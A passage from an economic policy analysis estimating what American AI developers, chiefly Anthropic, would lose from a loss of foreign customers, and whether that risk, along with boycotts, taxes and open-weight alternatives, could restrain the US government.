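A developer that loses its foreign customers loses their payments but no longer has to serve them. The funding it loses is

*F* = *s* × *R* × (1 − *c*),

where *s* is the foreign revenue share, *R* is revenue over the period, and *c* is the fraction of the lost revenue that the developer saves because those customers no longer need serving. If foreign customers paid $10 billion and the developer saves $2 billion by not serving them, *c* is 0.2 and *F* is $8 billion. The formula leaves out any new sales that replace the lost ones.

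The next table applies it to Anthropic, with *s* at 29.4%. The last row uses the estimated run-rate of $80 billion at the end of October. The company saves *c* dollars for each dollar of revenue it loses, so a *c* of 0.4 means it saves 40 cents.

| Period | Revenue (*R*) | Funding lost if *c* = 0 | Funding lost if *c* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $4.8 billion | $2.9 billion |
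| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $5.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| One year at October's rate | $80 billion | $23.5 billion | $14.1 billion |

If Anthropic had lost all foreign sales in the first half of 2026 and saved nothing by not serving those customers, its operating cash inflow of $3.9 billion would have become an outflow of about $0.9 billion. With *c* at 0.4, it would still have had an inflow of about $1.1 billion. Anthropic therefore depended on foreign customers for its positive operating cash flow only if it could save very little by not serving them.

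In the third quarter, the loss without savings would have equalled about half of the compute and infrastructure expense. This result depends somewhat on the foreign share of revenue used. At Anthropic's older 2025 share of about a third, the loss would have been nearly $5.7 billion, or 57% of the expense.

### How much a developer could save, and how soon

In the first weeks, *c* would be close to zero because Anthropic would owe the same rent on its chips whether they served foreign customers or sat idle. It would save the cut that cloud companies take from sales through their marketplaces, which is about 6–10% of revenue across the whole business, so *c* might start at a little under 0.1.

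Without foreign customers, Anthropic could give up some capacity within months. It has rented a lot of compute on short-term contracts, and Nolan reports that it already plans to replace this with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centres open. It could let the most expensive contracts lapse sooner than planned. It could also cancel most of the capacity it rents from SpaceX, xAI's owner, at 90 days' notice.

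Compute for customers cost Anthropic about 15% of revenue in the first half of 2026, which roughly limits how much it could save. Adding the cloud companies' cut brings *c* to between 0.21 and 0.25. If the capacity Anthropic gave up cost twice the average, because it came from short-term contracts, the compute saving would be 30% of lost revenue and *c* would be between 0.36 and 0.40. The higher value in the table is therefore close to the best that Anthropic could expect, unless serving customers has become much more expensive since June.

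Anthropic could cut its spending by more than this, but only by giving up compute that it uses for other work. Its SpaceX contract costs $1.25 billion a month, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a page by the investment platform Augment. Ending the contract would save $3.75 billion a quarter, equal to 75% of what foreign customers paid in the third quarter. Serving those customers probably took less than $1 billion of compute, so most of the cut would fall on research or on American customers. A home government that values its country's lead in AI would consider that harmful, even if the cut restored the company's finances.

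Over a year or more, Anthropic could run experiments on the chips that foreign customers no longer needed. It could also sign fewer new compute contracts, since it normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It might also sublet capacity to another company, if its contracts allow. Short-term compute was scarce and expensive in autumn 2026, so a single developer with spare chips might have rented them out for more than it paid.

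That would be much harder if a ban covered every American developer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would all have spare capacity in the same weeks, and the price of short-term compute would probably fall. *c* would then rise more slowly for each developer than if it were the only one to lose its foreign customers.

### Anthropic's reserves against its commitments

Anthropic could cover the direct loss for years. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. At the end of June, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies that held more cash, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026).

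It has since raised about $117.6 billion more. Its November share sale brought in about $91.6 billion before fees, and seven business partners bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed. The new money equals five years of foreign sales at October's rate. Adding the September figure brings the total to roughly $264 billion, before fees and any spending since.

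These reserves also have to support the compute commitments, of which $70.7 billion falls due by September 2027. At October's rate, Anthropic's revenue is $80 billion a year, about $9 billion more than that amount. Without foreign customers, revenue would be $56.5 billion, about $14 billion less than the commitments, and the company would still have to pay its staff and other costs. It could easily cover that shortfall from reserves.

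After 2027, Anthropic's commitments average $117 billion a year, well above October's revenue rate even if it keeps every foreign customer. Williams estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recover what it has promised to spend. If revenue reached $200 billion a year and the foreign share stayed the same, foreign customers would pay $59 billion a year. Losing that revenue would use up $264 billion in about four and a half years, even if Anthropic had no other shortfall to cover.

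Foreign revenue is therefore easy to replace from reserves at first, but becomes harder to replace as the commitments grow. A government that considered only the next year would see that Anthropic has far more cash than it stands to lose, but by 2030 the company would need to find several times as much money. It could find more customers at home, or the state could pay, but so far the money has usually come from investors.

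### What a lost market does to the price of capital

Investors decide what to pay for a developer's shares by estimating its future profits, including profits from foreign sales. If a ban closes foreign markets, those estimates fall. The developer then loses the foreign sales and also raises less money from selling the same number of shares.

Anthropic's November sale of 1.103 billion shares to the public at $83 each shows how large this effect could be. If Washington had banned all foreign sales shortly before, and investors had cut the price by 29.4%, in line with the lost revenue, the shares would have sold for about $58.60 each. Anthropic would have received $64.7 billion, which is $26.9 billion less than it did. The shortfall is more than a year of foreign sales at October's rate. To raise the original sum, Anthropic would have had to sell about 1.56 billion shares, 42% more, and existing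 shareholders would have owned less of the company.

The real fall in price could have been larger, since profits usually fall faster than revenue when costs are fixed. A company with $100 billion of revenue and $80 billion of fixed costs makes a profit of $20 billion, but if its revenue falls by $29 billion, it loses $9 billion. Investors might also have feared that Washington would close more markets, and that fear would have lowered the value of other American developers too. But the price would have fallen less if investors expected American customers to use the spare capacity.

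Some evidence suggests that these companies' value responds to news about sales. When reports in October put Anthropic's third-quarter growth well below the previous quarter's, its expected value in prediction markets fell by only about 4%, according to Mowshowitz, who thought that traders had already anticipated much of the slowdown. But investors then anticipated a valuation of $1.8–2.0 trillion, according to Tully, so a 4% fall would be $72–80 billion. Because the slowdown came from the market rather than a government, it does not show how investors would respond to a ban.

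A lower share price would also make it more expensive to pay employees. Anthropic pays staff partly in shares, which is one reason its operations generated cash in a period when they made an accounting loss. If the shares lost value, the company would have to issue more of them or pay more in cash.

Lenders would also ask for higher interest, or lend less, if a developer had just lost over a quarter of its revenue. They receive only interest however well the developer does, so they care most about whether it could still pay in a bad year. According to Augment, banks were reportedly dividing up a chip lease for Anthropic worth about $36 billion in June 2026. On financing of that size, each additional percentage point of interest costs about $360 million a year.

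The effect of a ban therefore depends heavily on its timing. Anthropic already has the money from its November sale and would keep it even if its share price later fell. The higher cost of capital would affect it only when it next sold shares or borrowed. A ban would probably affect OpenAI sooner, because it makes losses and has not yet listed its shares. A government could choose to act just after its developers had raised money, when their finances were strongest.

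### Foreign investors as a second source

Foreign investors also supply some of the capital that pays for American compute. Fortune (2026) lists sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi among Anthropic's backers. These funds invest state money, so a dispute with one of these countries could affect a developer's investors as well as its customers. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investment company, is a large shareholder in OpenAI.

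The seven partners that bought $26.0 billion of Anthropic's shares in November included TSMC Partners, an investment arm of the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. The others were the American companies AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic gave only the combined total for all seven, so the size of TSMC's purchase is unknown.

Foreigners could also have bought shares in the public sale. The banks that handled it included Barclays, Deutsche Bank, BNP Paribas, Mizuho and several other foreign firms with clients around the world. If foreign investors supplied only a fifth of the $117.6 billion that Anthropic raised that month, they provided $23.5 billion, as much as foreign customers would pay in a year at October's rate.

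Anthropic can spend nearly all of the new capital it raises on compute, but it has to use part of each customer's payment to serve that customer. In return for their capital, investors receive a claim on future profits.

Investors usually cannot take back money they have already paid in, though a large sale of shares might lower the price and make the next funding round more expensive. Promised money is less secure, because an investor who agreed to pay in instalments might try to withhold the later ones, and a bank can refuse to lend under a credit line if the company has broken the line's conditions.

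Foreign investors have the most influence before they invest. In the spring of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both raising tens of billions of dollars, a group of sovereign funds could have asked for assurances about their countries' access to the models. By the end of November, Anthropic had enough cash to do without new investors for some time. Its foreign customers could still stop paying within weeks if they had another supplier or could manage without one.

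## Whether foreign customers could take their business elsewhere

Foreign customers can restrain a home state only if they could bear to stop buying. Suppose that moving to the best alternative would cost a customer *D* dollars a year, counting the loss of a better model and the effort of moving, minus any saving on price, and would spare it *H* dollars a year of expected harm from the home state's conduct, such as the risk of a sudden cutoff. The conduct affects the customer's decision only when *D* is between zero and *H*, because the customer stays despite the conduct if *D* is greater than *H*, and has a reason to leave even if the home state behaves well if *D* is negative.

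A bank that would lose $3 million a year by moving, and expects $1 million of harm from staying, will complain and keep paying. If a better alternative cuts the cost of moving to $500,000 a year, the bank will leave over the same expected harm.

### Moving software, data and contracts

For simple software, changing models can take minutes. Many developers accept requests in the format that OpenAI uses, so a programmer only has to send the requests to a different address. Willison (2026) tried Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day Moonshot launched it, using a general-purpose command for any service that accepts this format (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

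Larger systems are harder to move. Each provider has its own format for letting a model operate outside tools, and some also store a customer's documents and the model's memory of past work. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) identifies both the formats and the storage as sources of lock-in. A company may also have fine-tuned one provider's model or designed a product around its features. But a company has already done much of the work of switching if it has a routing layer between its software and the models, which lets it send requests to several providers. Many businesses now use one, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026).

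Moving a long conversation to a new provider costs less than it first appears. A provider that has already processed a conversation keeps the result in a cache and charges much less to continue it. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) reports an experiment that sent identical histories to a DeepSeek model with a cached copy and a Qwen model without one. At 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the Qwen request cost about 26 times as much as the cached DeepSeek request, but 44% less than DeepSeek charged for the same history without a cache. A customer who switches loses the discount only once, because the new provider's own cache discount starts with the next request.

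Leaving an American cloud company is much harder than leaving an American model. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) lists obstacles including fees for taking data out, proprietary data formats, long contracts and staff trained on one company's tools. Amazon offers around 200 cloud services, while the French company OVHcloud offers about 80, so a customer may need several European suppliers to replace one American one. The EU's Data Act gives customers a right to switch, but it doesn't expand the range of services European suppliers offer.

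A German manufacturer that buys Claude through Amazon could instead run an open-weight model on Amazon's machines. Anthropic would lose the sale, but Amazon, also an American company, would still receive part of the money. The United States as a whole would therefore lose less revenue than Anthropic would.

Data rules can give foreign customers reasons to leave American providers or to stay. American law can oblige these providers to hand over data stored abroad, and a Microsoft representative told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee this would not happen. Moving to Moonshot's own service would give the data to a Chinese company instead. Running a downloaded model in a European company's data centre avoids both problems, if the customer can get the hardware.

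### How good the alternatives are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier, because by this method a model falls another day behind each day until its developer improves it.

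Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. But an overall score hides large differences between tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, nearly matched OpenAI's Sol at operating a computer through typed commands but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 by 92 Elo points in professional knowledge work. On the standard Elo scale, that means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

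Kimi K3 also did worse at hacking, which matters to governments that want models to find weaknesses in their own networks. *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts that British and American government testers gave models a simulated 32-step attack. The best American models completed an average of 28.5 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. K3.1 Pro may have narrowed these gaps.

Willison notes that K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI charges the same $2 and $10 for GPT-6.1 Sol, so a customer who wants a cheaper model doesn't have to leave American suppliers.

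A customer wary of both American and Chinese companies has fewer options. The French developer Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with about one trillion parameters, in late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Raschka ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models, so Large 4 was probably at least three months behind the best closed models. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how European worries about foreign control helped Mistral raise money, including a €1.7 billion round in September 2025 led by the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML.

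Ergo is American, but a foreign company could download it and avoid paying Anthropic or OpenAI. It could suit a customer who fears a cutoff but does not want a Chinese model. If that customer relied on Amazon for later versions, it would still be exposed to US government restrictions.

National model projects mostly have narrower aims. India's Sarvam models serve Indian languages in health and education, and a British consortium has been building an open-weight model on a public supercomputer and plans to release it in late 2026. Adapting an existing open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. An adapted model can improve public services where American models are weak, but it will not replace a frontier model for difficult programming.

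### What a downloaded model secures

A downloaded open-weight model runs from the customer's own copy of its files, so neither Moonshot nor any government can switch it off remotely. A government could still ban its use within its territory or order cloud companies to stop hosting it. The US government debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

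The developer can also stop releasing new versions. If the best open-weight model is four months behind the frontier today and its users get no update for a year, they will be sixteen months behind. A stored copy therefore protects users well against a sudden cutoff but much less against a long one.

The customer also needs hardware. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 3 terabytes of memory, far more than a single chip has. Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) to run Kimi K3. Outside China, accelerators are mostly American designs subject to American export controls. The customer's existing chips would normally keep working after a cutoff, but it might be unable to buy more.

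Smaller models need less equipment but score lower. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leader on Artificial Analysis' index in September 2026, and the best for a single chip scored 23 points below. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData also asked 1,411 developers what hindered their use of open models. The most common answer was infrastructure and computing costs, at 27%, while only 17% said the models did not perform well enough.

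Customers who can't host a model themselves can rent capacity, but three American companies hold about 70% of the European cloud market. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that most countries can neither train nor host frontier models. For them, running a free model on a rented American server means depending on an American cloud company instead of an American developer.

Chinese developers may not have the capacity to serve everyone either. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run short of computing power. Other companies could host the model once Moonshot released the weights, but they also needed chips.

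### What governments have done to rely less on American AI

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act*. The Act would grade cloud services at four levels of sovereignty and require each member state to decide which public-sector uses need which level. It also aims to triple Europe's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The Commission estimated that the EU had about 12.4 gigawatts installed in 2025, almost 3 gigawatts short of demand.

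The proposal had not become law as of 18 November, when the European Parliament last updated its briefing on the bill, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). In a legal analysis, *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), Inside Global Tech expected the sovereignty levels to be among the most contested provisions. Peters (2026), writing for an association of technology companies, attacked the proposal in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*.

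Other critics think the Act would change too little. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), written with a University of Amsterdam law professor, argues that it is more likely to preserve the status quo. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*, non-European companies could even qualify for the third of the four levels under certain conditions, including EU recognition that their home country protects personal data adequately.

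Some member states have already acted. France requires certified cloud services for sensitive data and has replaced American video-conferencing software in its public services. Finland postponed moving its election system to Amazon's cloud, and the Dutch parliament called on its government to rely less on American cloud companies. These measures affect only a small part of the market. European companies' share of their own cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

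Governments elsewhere have spent heavily on AI, as the table shows. *Sovereign by necessity?* compiles the figures from other studies and mixes money already spent with targets.

| Place | Money | Result by mid-2026 | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | €200 billion target for InvestAI | Plans for four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips |
| UK | £2 billion for public computing by 2030, and £500 million for domestic AI companies | Public capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaFLOPS in a year | American frontier models |
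| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion since early 2024, at home and abroad | Falcon open-weight models, and an agreement for a 5-gigawatt campus | American chips and limits on cooperation with China |
| Saudi Arabia | More than $100 billion planned for the state company HUMAIN | Target of 2,200 megawatts of data centres | American technology and export rules |

These programmes have not shown that a country can do without American AI. In an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, about 70% of national projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. More than half of the projects therefore probably involved an American company. The Emirati and Saudi programmes may even increase American sales, since they buy American chips and work with American developers.

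Even a rich country like Britain is far from being able to replace foreign AI providers. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster for training a single frontier model draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain could use its public machines to keep some government services running after a cutoff, but serving most British businesses would take far more capacity.

### Why a boycott needs several countries

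Suppose a developer earns $100 billion a year. A bloc of countries supplies 15% of this, and seven other countries supply 2% each. These shares are assumptions, chosen to total 29%, which is close to Anthropic's foreign share. The last column assumes that the rest of the developer's business grows by 50% a year.

| Who stops buying | Annual revenue lost | Time until revenue returns to its earlier level |
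|---|---|---|
| One country | $2 billion | 18 days |
| All seven countries | $14 billion | 4.5 months |
| The bloc | $15 billion | 5 months |
| The bloc and three countries | $21 billion | 7 months |
| The bloc and all seven countries | $29 billion | 10 months |

Growth does not undo the loss, because the developer would have grown without the boycott too. But one country would find it hard to persuade a government to change its policy over a loss equal to 18 days' growth.

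Now suppose the home state would give way only if the developer lost at least 20% of its revenue. Neither the bloc alone nor the seven countries together could cause that loss, but the bloc and any three of the seven could. Each of the seven therefore has reason to stay out, because its boycott achieves nothing if fewer than two of the others join, and if three or more join, it gets the benefit without giving up its access.

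One country's choice affects whether the boycott succeeds only when exactly two of the other six join. If the bloc takes part and each of those six has an even chance of joining, the probability of this is 15/64, or about 23%. A country guided only by its own interests would therefore join only if success were worth more than four times what it would lose by boycotting.

A boycott agreement that took effect only once the bloc and three countries had signed would help. No boycott would start without enough members to work, and each of the three countries would know that its withdrawal would make the boycott fail. But persuading three countries to volunteer while the other four kept buying would be hard. The home state could also divide the group by offering exemptions, as Washington did for certain trusted partners in June 2026.

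The EU can solve part of this problem internally because it makes law for 27 countries. Under the proposed cloud act, however, each member state would assess its own risks, so governments could still make different choices. Most private companies would also remain free to buy American models, and those that did would have an advantage over rivals that switched.

A joint boycott would also require far more computing power than one country's departure. If serving customers costs the developer 15% of revenue, as it did for Anthropic in early 2026, the bloc's $15 billion of purchases uses about $2.25 billion of compute a year. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion, or roughly $1 billion a year over four years, so the bloc would need two or three clusters to replace this one developer, about half of what the EU plans to build under InvestAI. Replacing OpenAI and Google as well would take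 more.

One small country could probably find that capacity, but its departure would hardly hurt the developer. Losing a large bloc could hurt the developer badly, but the bloc would need years to prepare, and the home state could use that time to find other customers for its developers.

### Taxing American AI instead of refusing it

A government can reduce a developer's foreign income by taxing purchases of its service, while citizens go on using it. In the example, a 20% tax on the bloc's purchases would take $3 billion a year, more than the developer would lose if one small country stopped buying. The bloc could spend the money on its own data centres. A small country could also start such a tax alone, since it would collect revenue even if no other country joined.

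The calculation assumes that the developer pays the tax out of its own income. If customers have no good alternative, the developer can raise prices instead. In 2020, Britain introduced a 2% tax on revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces, and Google responded by adding a 2% charge to advertisements shown in Britain. The tax still raised money for the British government, but Google passed much of the cost to advertisers.

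A tax also invites retaliation from the home state. President Donald Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3% digital services tax. In June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, Canada announced that it would withdraw the tax. A tax on AI may cost a country more than it expects if it depends on the United States for other trade.

Governments can also limit American companies to part of a market. The proposed EU act would let public buyers give extra credit to bids that add value in Europe. This could gradually shift some public spending without forcing, for example, a hospital to give up a model it needs. The effect on a developer's total revenue would be small at first.

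### Which side depends more on the other

Buying patterns in 2025 suggested that customers would not leave easily. From May to September, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends requests to many providers, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Customers paid $1.86 per million tokens for closed models, even though they had easy access to open models that performed about 90% as well at an eighth of the price.

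*State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's data, also found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5–0.7% more. This is weaker evidence because it compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better. It doesn't show what customers would do if a close substitute appeared at half the price.

Mozilla reports that by August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were open-weight, seven of them built by Chinese developers. The software company Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. Customers can evidently leave within a year when switching is easy and substitutes improve.

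But OpenRouter's customers are unusual because they already use software built for switching. Anthropic's foreign revenue rose more than sixfold in 2026, even as open-weight models became more widely used, and most of Anthropic's income came from large companies. Those companies probably have more software to rewrite than OpenRouter's customers do, and more to lose from mistakes. For demanding work, foreign customers still seem to need American developers more than the developers need any one country. That imbalance gives the US government the kind of leverage Hirschman described.

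For routine work, such as sorting messages or summarising documents, *D* may already be close to zero or below it. Developers could easily lose foreign revenue from such work, but this would not necessarily restrain the home state, because customers who leave for a lower price would do so whatever the US government did. The argument that foreign revenue restrains the home state is strongest for work between these two kinds, where customers prefer the American model but could manage with another.

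*Token Economics for LLM Agents* argues that open-weight models put pressure on the prices of closed ones mainly because customers could switch, even if few do. A credible fallback could give foreign governments similar leverage, provided that they keep buying American models as long as the US government behaves acceptably.

Unlike a boycott, leaving for self-protection doesn't require customers to coordinate. A bank that installs its own model because it fears a cutoff is protected whether or not other banks do the same. Many such decisions could reduce foreign revenue without any agreement between governments, and that revenue would be hard to win back. Once the bank has paid for its own chips and rewritten its software, it has little reason to return, even if the US government promises to act better.

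## How lost foreign sales could change a government's decision

A home state that considers cutting off or coercing foreign customers has to compare what it would gain with what its own developers would lose. It holds back when

*p* × *L* × *w* > *B*.

Here *p* is the chance that the government's action drives customers away, *L* is the revenue developers would then lose each year, *w* is the weight the government gives each dollar of that loss, and *B* is what it expects to gain each year by acting. If officials value a dollar of developers' revenue as much as a dollar of public money, *w* is 1. It is lower if they care little about developers, and higher if the loss harms something else they value.

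The left side is easy to overstate. *L* should include only sales the developer cannot replace, which are its vulnerability. *p* should include only the extra chance of departure that the act creates.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned revenue at a rate of $67.8 billion a year. Roughly a third of its revenue came from abroad in 2025, and at that share its foreign sales would be $22.6 billion a year. Suppose the government's act had a 50% chance of driving away all these foreign customers, and the company could replace none of the lost revenue. The expected loss, *p* × *L*, would be $11.3 billion a year. For scale, Congress authorised about $901 billion for national defence in fiscal year 2026. The table shows how the comparison changes with *w*.

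| Weight per dollar lost (*w*) | *p* × *L* × *w* | Share of the defence budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $2.3 billion | 0.3% |
| 1 | $11.3 billion | 1.3% |
| 5 | $56.5 billion | 6.3% |
| 20 | $226 billion | 25% |

Officials who already spend $901 billion a year on defence could accept a loss of $11.3 billion for a fairly modest security gain, though the defence budget is not an estimate of *B*. President Trump has called for a $1.5 trillion defence budget for the following year, which would make the loss even smaller relative to spending.

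Other developers would lose sales too. If OpenAI and Google each lost as much as Anthropic, the expected loss would be about $34 billion, or 3.8% of the defence budget. A ban on a single country would cost much less. *p* would be 1, because the ban would end the sales. But if that country supplied 1% of Anthropic's revenue, *L* would be $680 million, which is less than seven hours of American defence spending. The risk of losing foreign revenue is therefore unlikely on its own to change the American government's decision unless *w* is well above 1.

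### How a company's loss becomes a government's concern

Trade mainly benefits the companies that do it, so any theory that lost trade restrains a state has to explain why officials would care. The political scientist Benjamin Fordham makes this point in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016), a set of reviews of a book on trade and war. He suggests that officials might care because trade affects the national economy, military capability or influence abroad, or because the people who profit from it have political power.

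Exporters use that political power when they lobby. In *Resisting Protectionism*, Milner (1988) asked why American and French industry did not demand protection from imports in the 1970s as it had in the 1920s, under similar conditions. She argued that many companies had since acquired export markets and foreign subsidiaries, which made protection costly to them. Companies with more foreign ties were less protectionist than mostly domestic ones. By this reasoning, Microsoft and Google, which earn about half their revenue abroad and could lose much of it to retaliation, have even more reason than Anthropic to oppose restrictions on foreign customers.

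A developer also has reason to lobby alone. Companies that sell identical goods share the benefit of a lower trade barrier, so each is tempted to leave the lobbying to the others. *Political Cleavages within Industry*, by In Song Kim, argues that this problem disappears when products differ, because each exporter can then seek a concession that mostly benefits itself. Claude and ChatGPT differ enough that Anthropic could ask for an exemption for Claude alone. But a government could also use such exemptions to divide the opposition, by granting one to the company that complains most effectively.

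Both studies concern trade barriers such as tariffs, where an exporter's usual opponents are companies that compete with imports. A developer that objects to a security order faces intelligence agencies, which may have classified evidence that the developer cannot see or rebut. Chipmakers have had the same problem with export controls. Some American companies might also welcome a cutoff. A software company whose German rival depends on Claude would gain an advantage, and American customers short of computing capacity could use the capacity that had served foreign customers.

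Lost tax revenue gives officials only a weak reason to care about lost foreign sales. If a developer lost $22.6 billion in sales and saved a fifth of that by not serving the customers, its profit would fall by $18.1 billion. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, the Treasury would lose $3.8 billion, so a government that cared only about this tax would have a *w* of about 0.17. The figure for Anthropic would be lower, because a company with operating losses pays little corporate tax.

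Falling share prices are harder to ignore because voters with retirement savings notice them at once. If Anthropic's shares fell 29.4%, in line with its foreign share of revenue, from the valuation that investors anticipated before it listed, shareholders would lose $530–590 billion, more than twenty times *L*. This loss overlaps with *L*, so the two should not be added together.

Market pressure has changed this administration's policy before. In April 2025 Trump paused most of his new country-specific tariffs a week after announcing them, and told reporters that he had been watching the bond market. The episode meets a demanding standard for restraint, because he had already decided on the tariffs before he drew back. But the tariffs had unsettled the bond market, where the US government borrows, and a fall in a few AI companies' shares might alarm officials much less.

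A government that sees AI as a contest with China may worry more about what the lost money would have paid for. Anthropic's reserves would let it keep buying compute for some time, so the early damage to research could be slight. But its Chinese competitors might gain immediately. If half of the lost $22.6 billion in business moved to Chinese models at half the price, Chinese developers would earn an extra $5.7 billion a year, about 80 times MiniMax's annualized 2025 revenue. Officials who care about the gap between the two countries would add this gain to the American loss.

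Lost foreign sales could probably affect a US government decision most through their effect on American influence abroad, because the government has made the spread of American AI a goal in itself. This route could also work against foreign customers more easily than the others.

### Exports as a source of influence

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. It invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications. The government can back selected packages with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. One stated aim is to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries".

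OpenAI had started a similar programme, OpenAI for Countries, two months earlier. It offers governments data centres on their own territory, versions of ChatGPT adapted to local needs, and funds for local start-ups. OpenAI said it would coordinate the work with the US government, and that partner countries would also invest in its American data centres. The first project was a large data centre in Abu Dhabi.

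An administration with this goal would see losing a customer as worse than just losing its payments. If the administration cut off one country that had bought a package, every other country considering one would have reason to look at Chinese offers, and years of promotion might be wasted. *w* could then be far above 1.

But a state that spreads its technology can also use the dependence this creates to influence other countries. Hirschman called this the influence effect in his 1945 book. His main example was Nazi Germany, which by 1938 bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied only about 1.5% of Germany's imports. Ending this trade would have severely damaged Bulgaria's economy but barely affected Germany's. The economist Barry Eichengreen notes that scholars mostly ignored the book when it appeared but have returned to it now that governments openly use trade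 for strategic ends.

Germany had power over Bulgaria because it bought Bulgaria's exports, and for most of the twentieth century states applied economic pressure by closing their own markets. Farrell and Newman explain in *Introducing a New Paper on Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that globalisation changed this. Companies now need access to a few worldwide networks, such as the system for clearing payments in dollars, and a state that controls access can shut out a company or a whole country.

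Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) argues that to exploit a network, a state needs both legal authority over its central points and domestic institutions able to use that authority. Its two main cases are the internet and SWIFT, the Belgian-based system through which banks send each other payment messages. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. The United States also gathered intelligence from the internet, but it lacked equally suitable institutions for denying others access to it.

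The United States meets both conditions for frontier AI, because the developers are American companies and the Commerce Department already runs an export licensing system. Neither condition depends on how much the central company earns abroad. SWIFT's business was almost entirely serving banks around the world, yet governments still used it.

Foreign sales can therefore increase *B* as well as *L*. Suppose each dollar of foreign sales adds *g* dollars a year to what the home state could gain by exploiting its customers' dependence, on top of a fixed gain *B*₀ that it would have anyway. Then *B* = *B*₀ + *gL*, and the government holds back when

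*L*(*pw* − *g*) > *B*₀.

With *p* at 0.5 and *w* at 1, *pw* is 0.5. If *g* is 0.2, each extra dollar of foreign sales adds 30 cents to the net cost of acting, so large enough sales would deter the government from acting. If *g* is 0.6, each extra dollar makes acting more attractive, so no volume of sales would deter it. The second case is more likely when customers lack a good alternative, because that lowers *p* and raises *g*.

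### When the developer will not defend its foreign sales

A developer may also give up foreign customers without an order from its government. Anthropic already refused to serve China, but Chinese companies could still use Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed this route in September 2025. It excludes any organisation in which companies from unsupported regions own more than 50%, directly or indirectly, wherever the organisation operates. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described this as the first public move of its kind by a major American AI company.

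Anthropic gave security reasons, mainly that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also had a commercial reason, since some of these sales might have reduced its later sales if customers used Claude's answers to train competing models, a technique called distillation.

The bar was expensive for a company of Anthropic's size at the time. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) puts the revenue it gave up at "several hundred million dollars", but gives no period. If the amount was $300–500 million a year, it equalled 7–11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. In the same statement, Amodei mentioned the company's support for strong export controls on chips, which would slow its Chinese competitors. Anthropic thus closed part of its own market and asked the government for tighter controls on another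 industry's exports, whereas Milner's reasoning would lead one to expect an exporter to argue for open markets.

*Microchips and sneakers*, a paper on trade in strategic goods, finds that trade's peaceful effects can fade when a weaker state becomes better able to turn what it buys into power. A foreign army can gain much more from a frontier model than from shoes, so the home state may see a security benefit in losing certain customers. The revenue from those customers is small compared with *B*.

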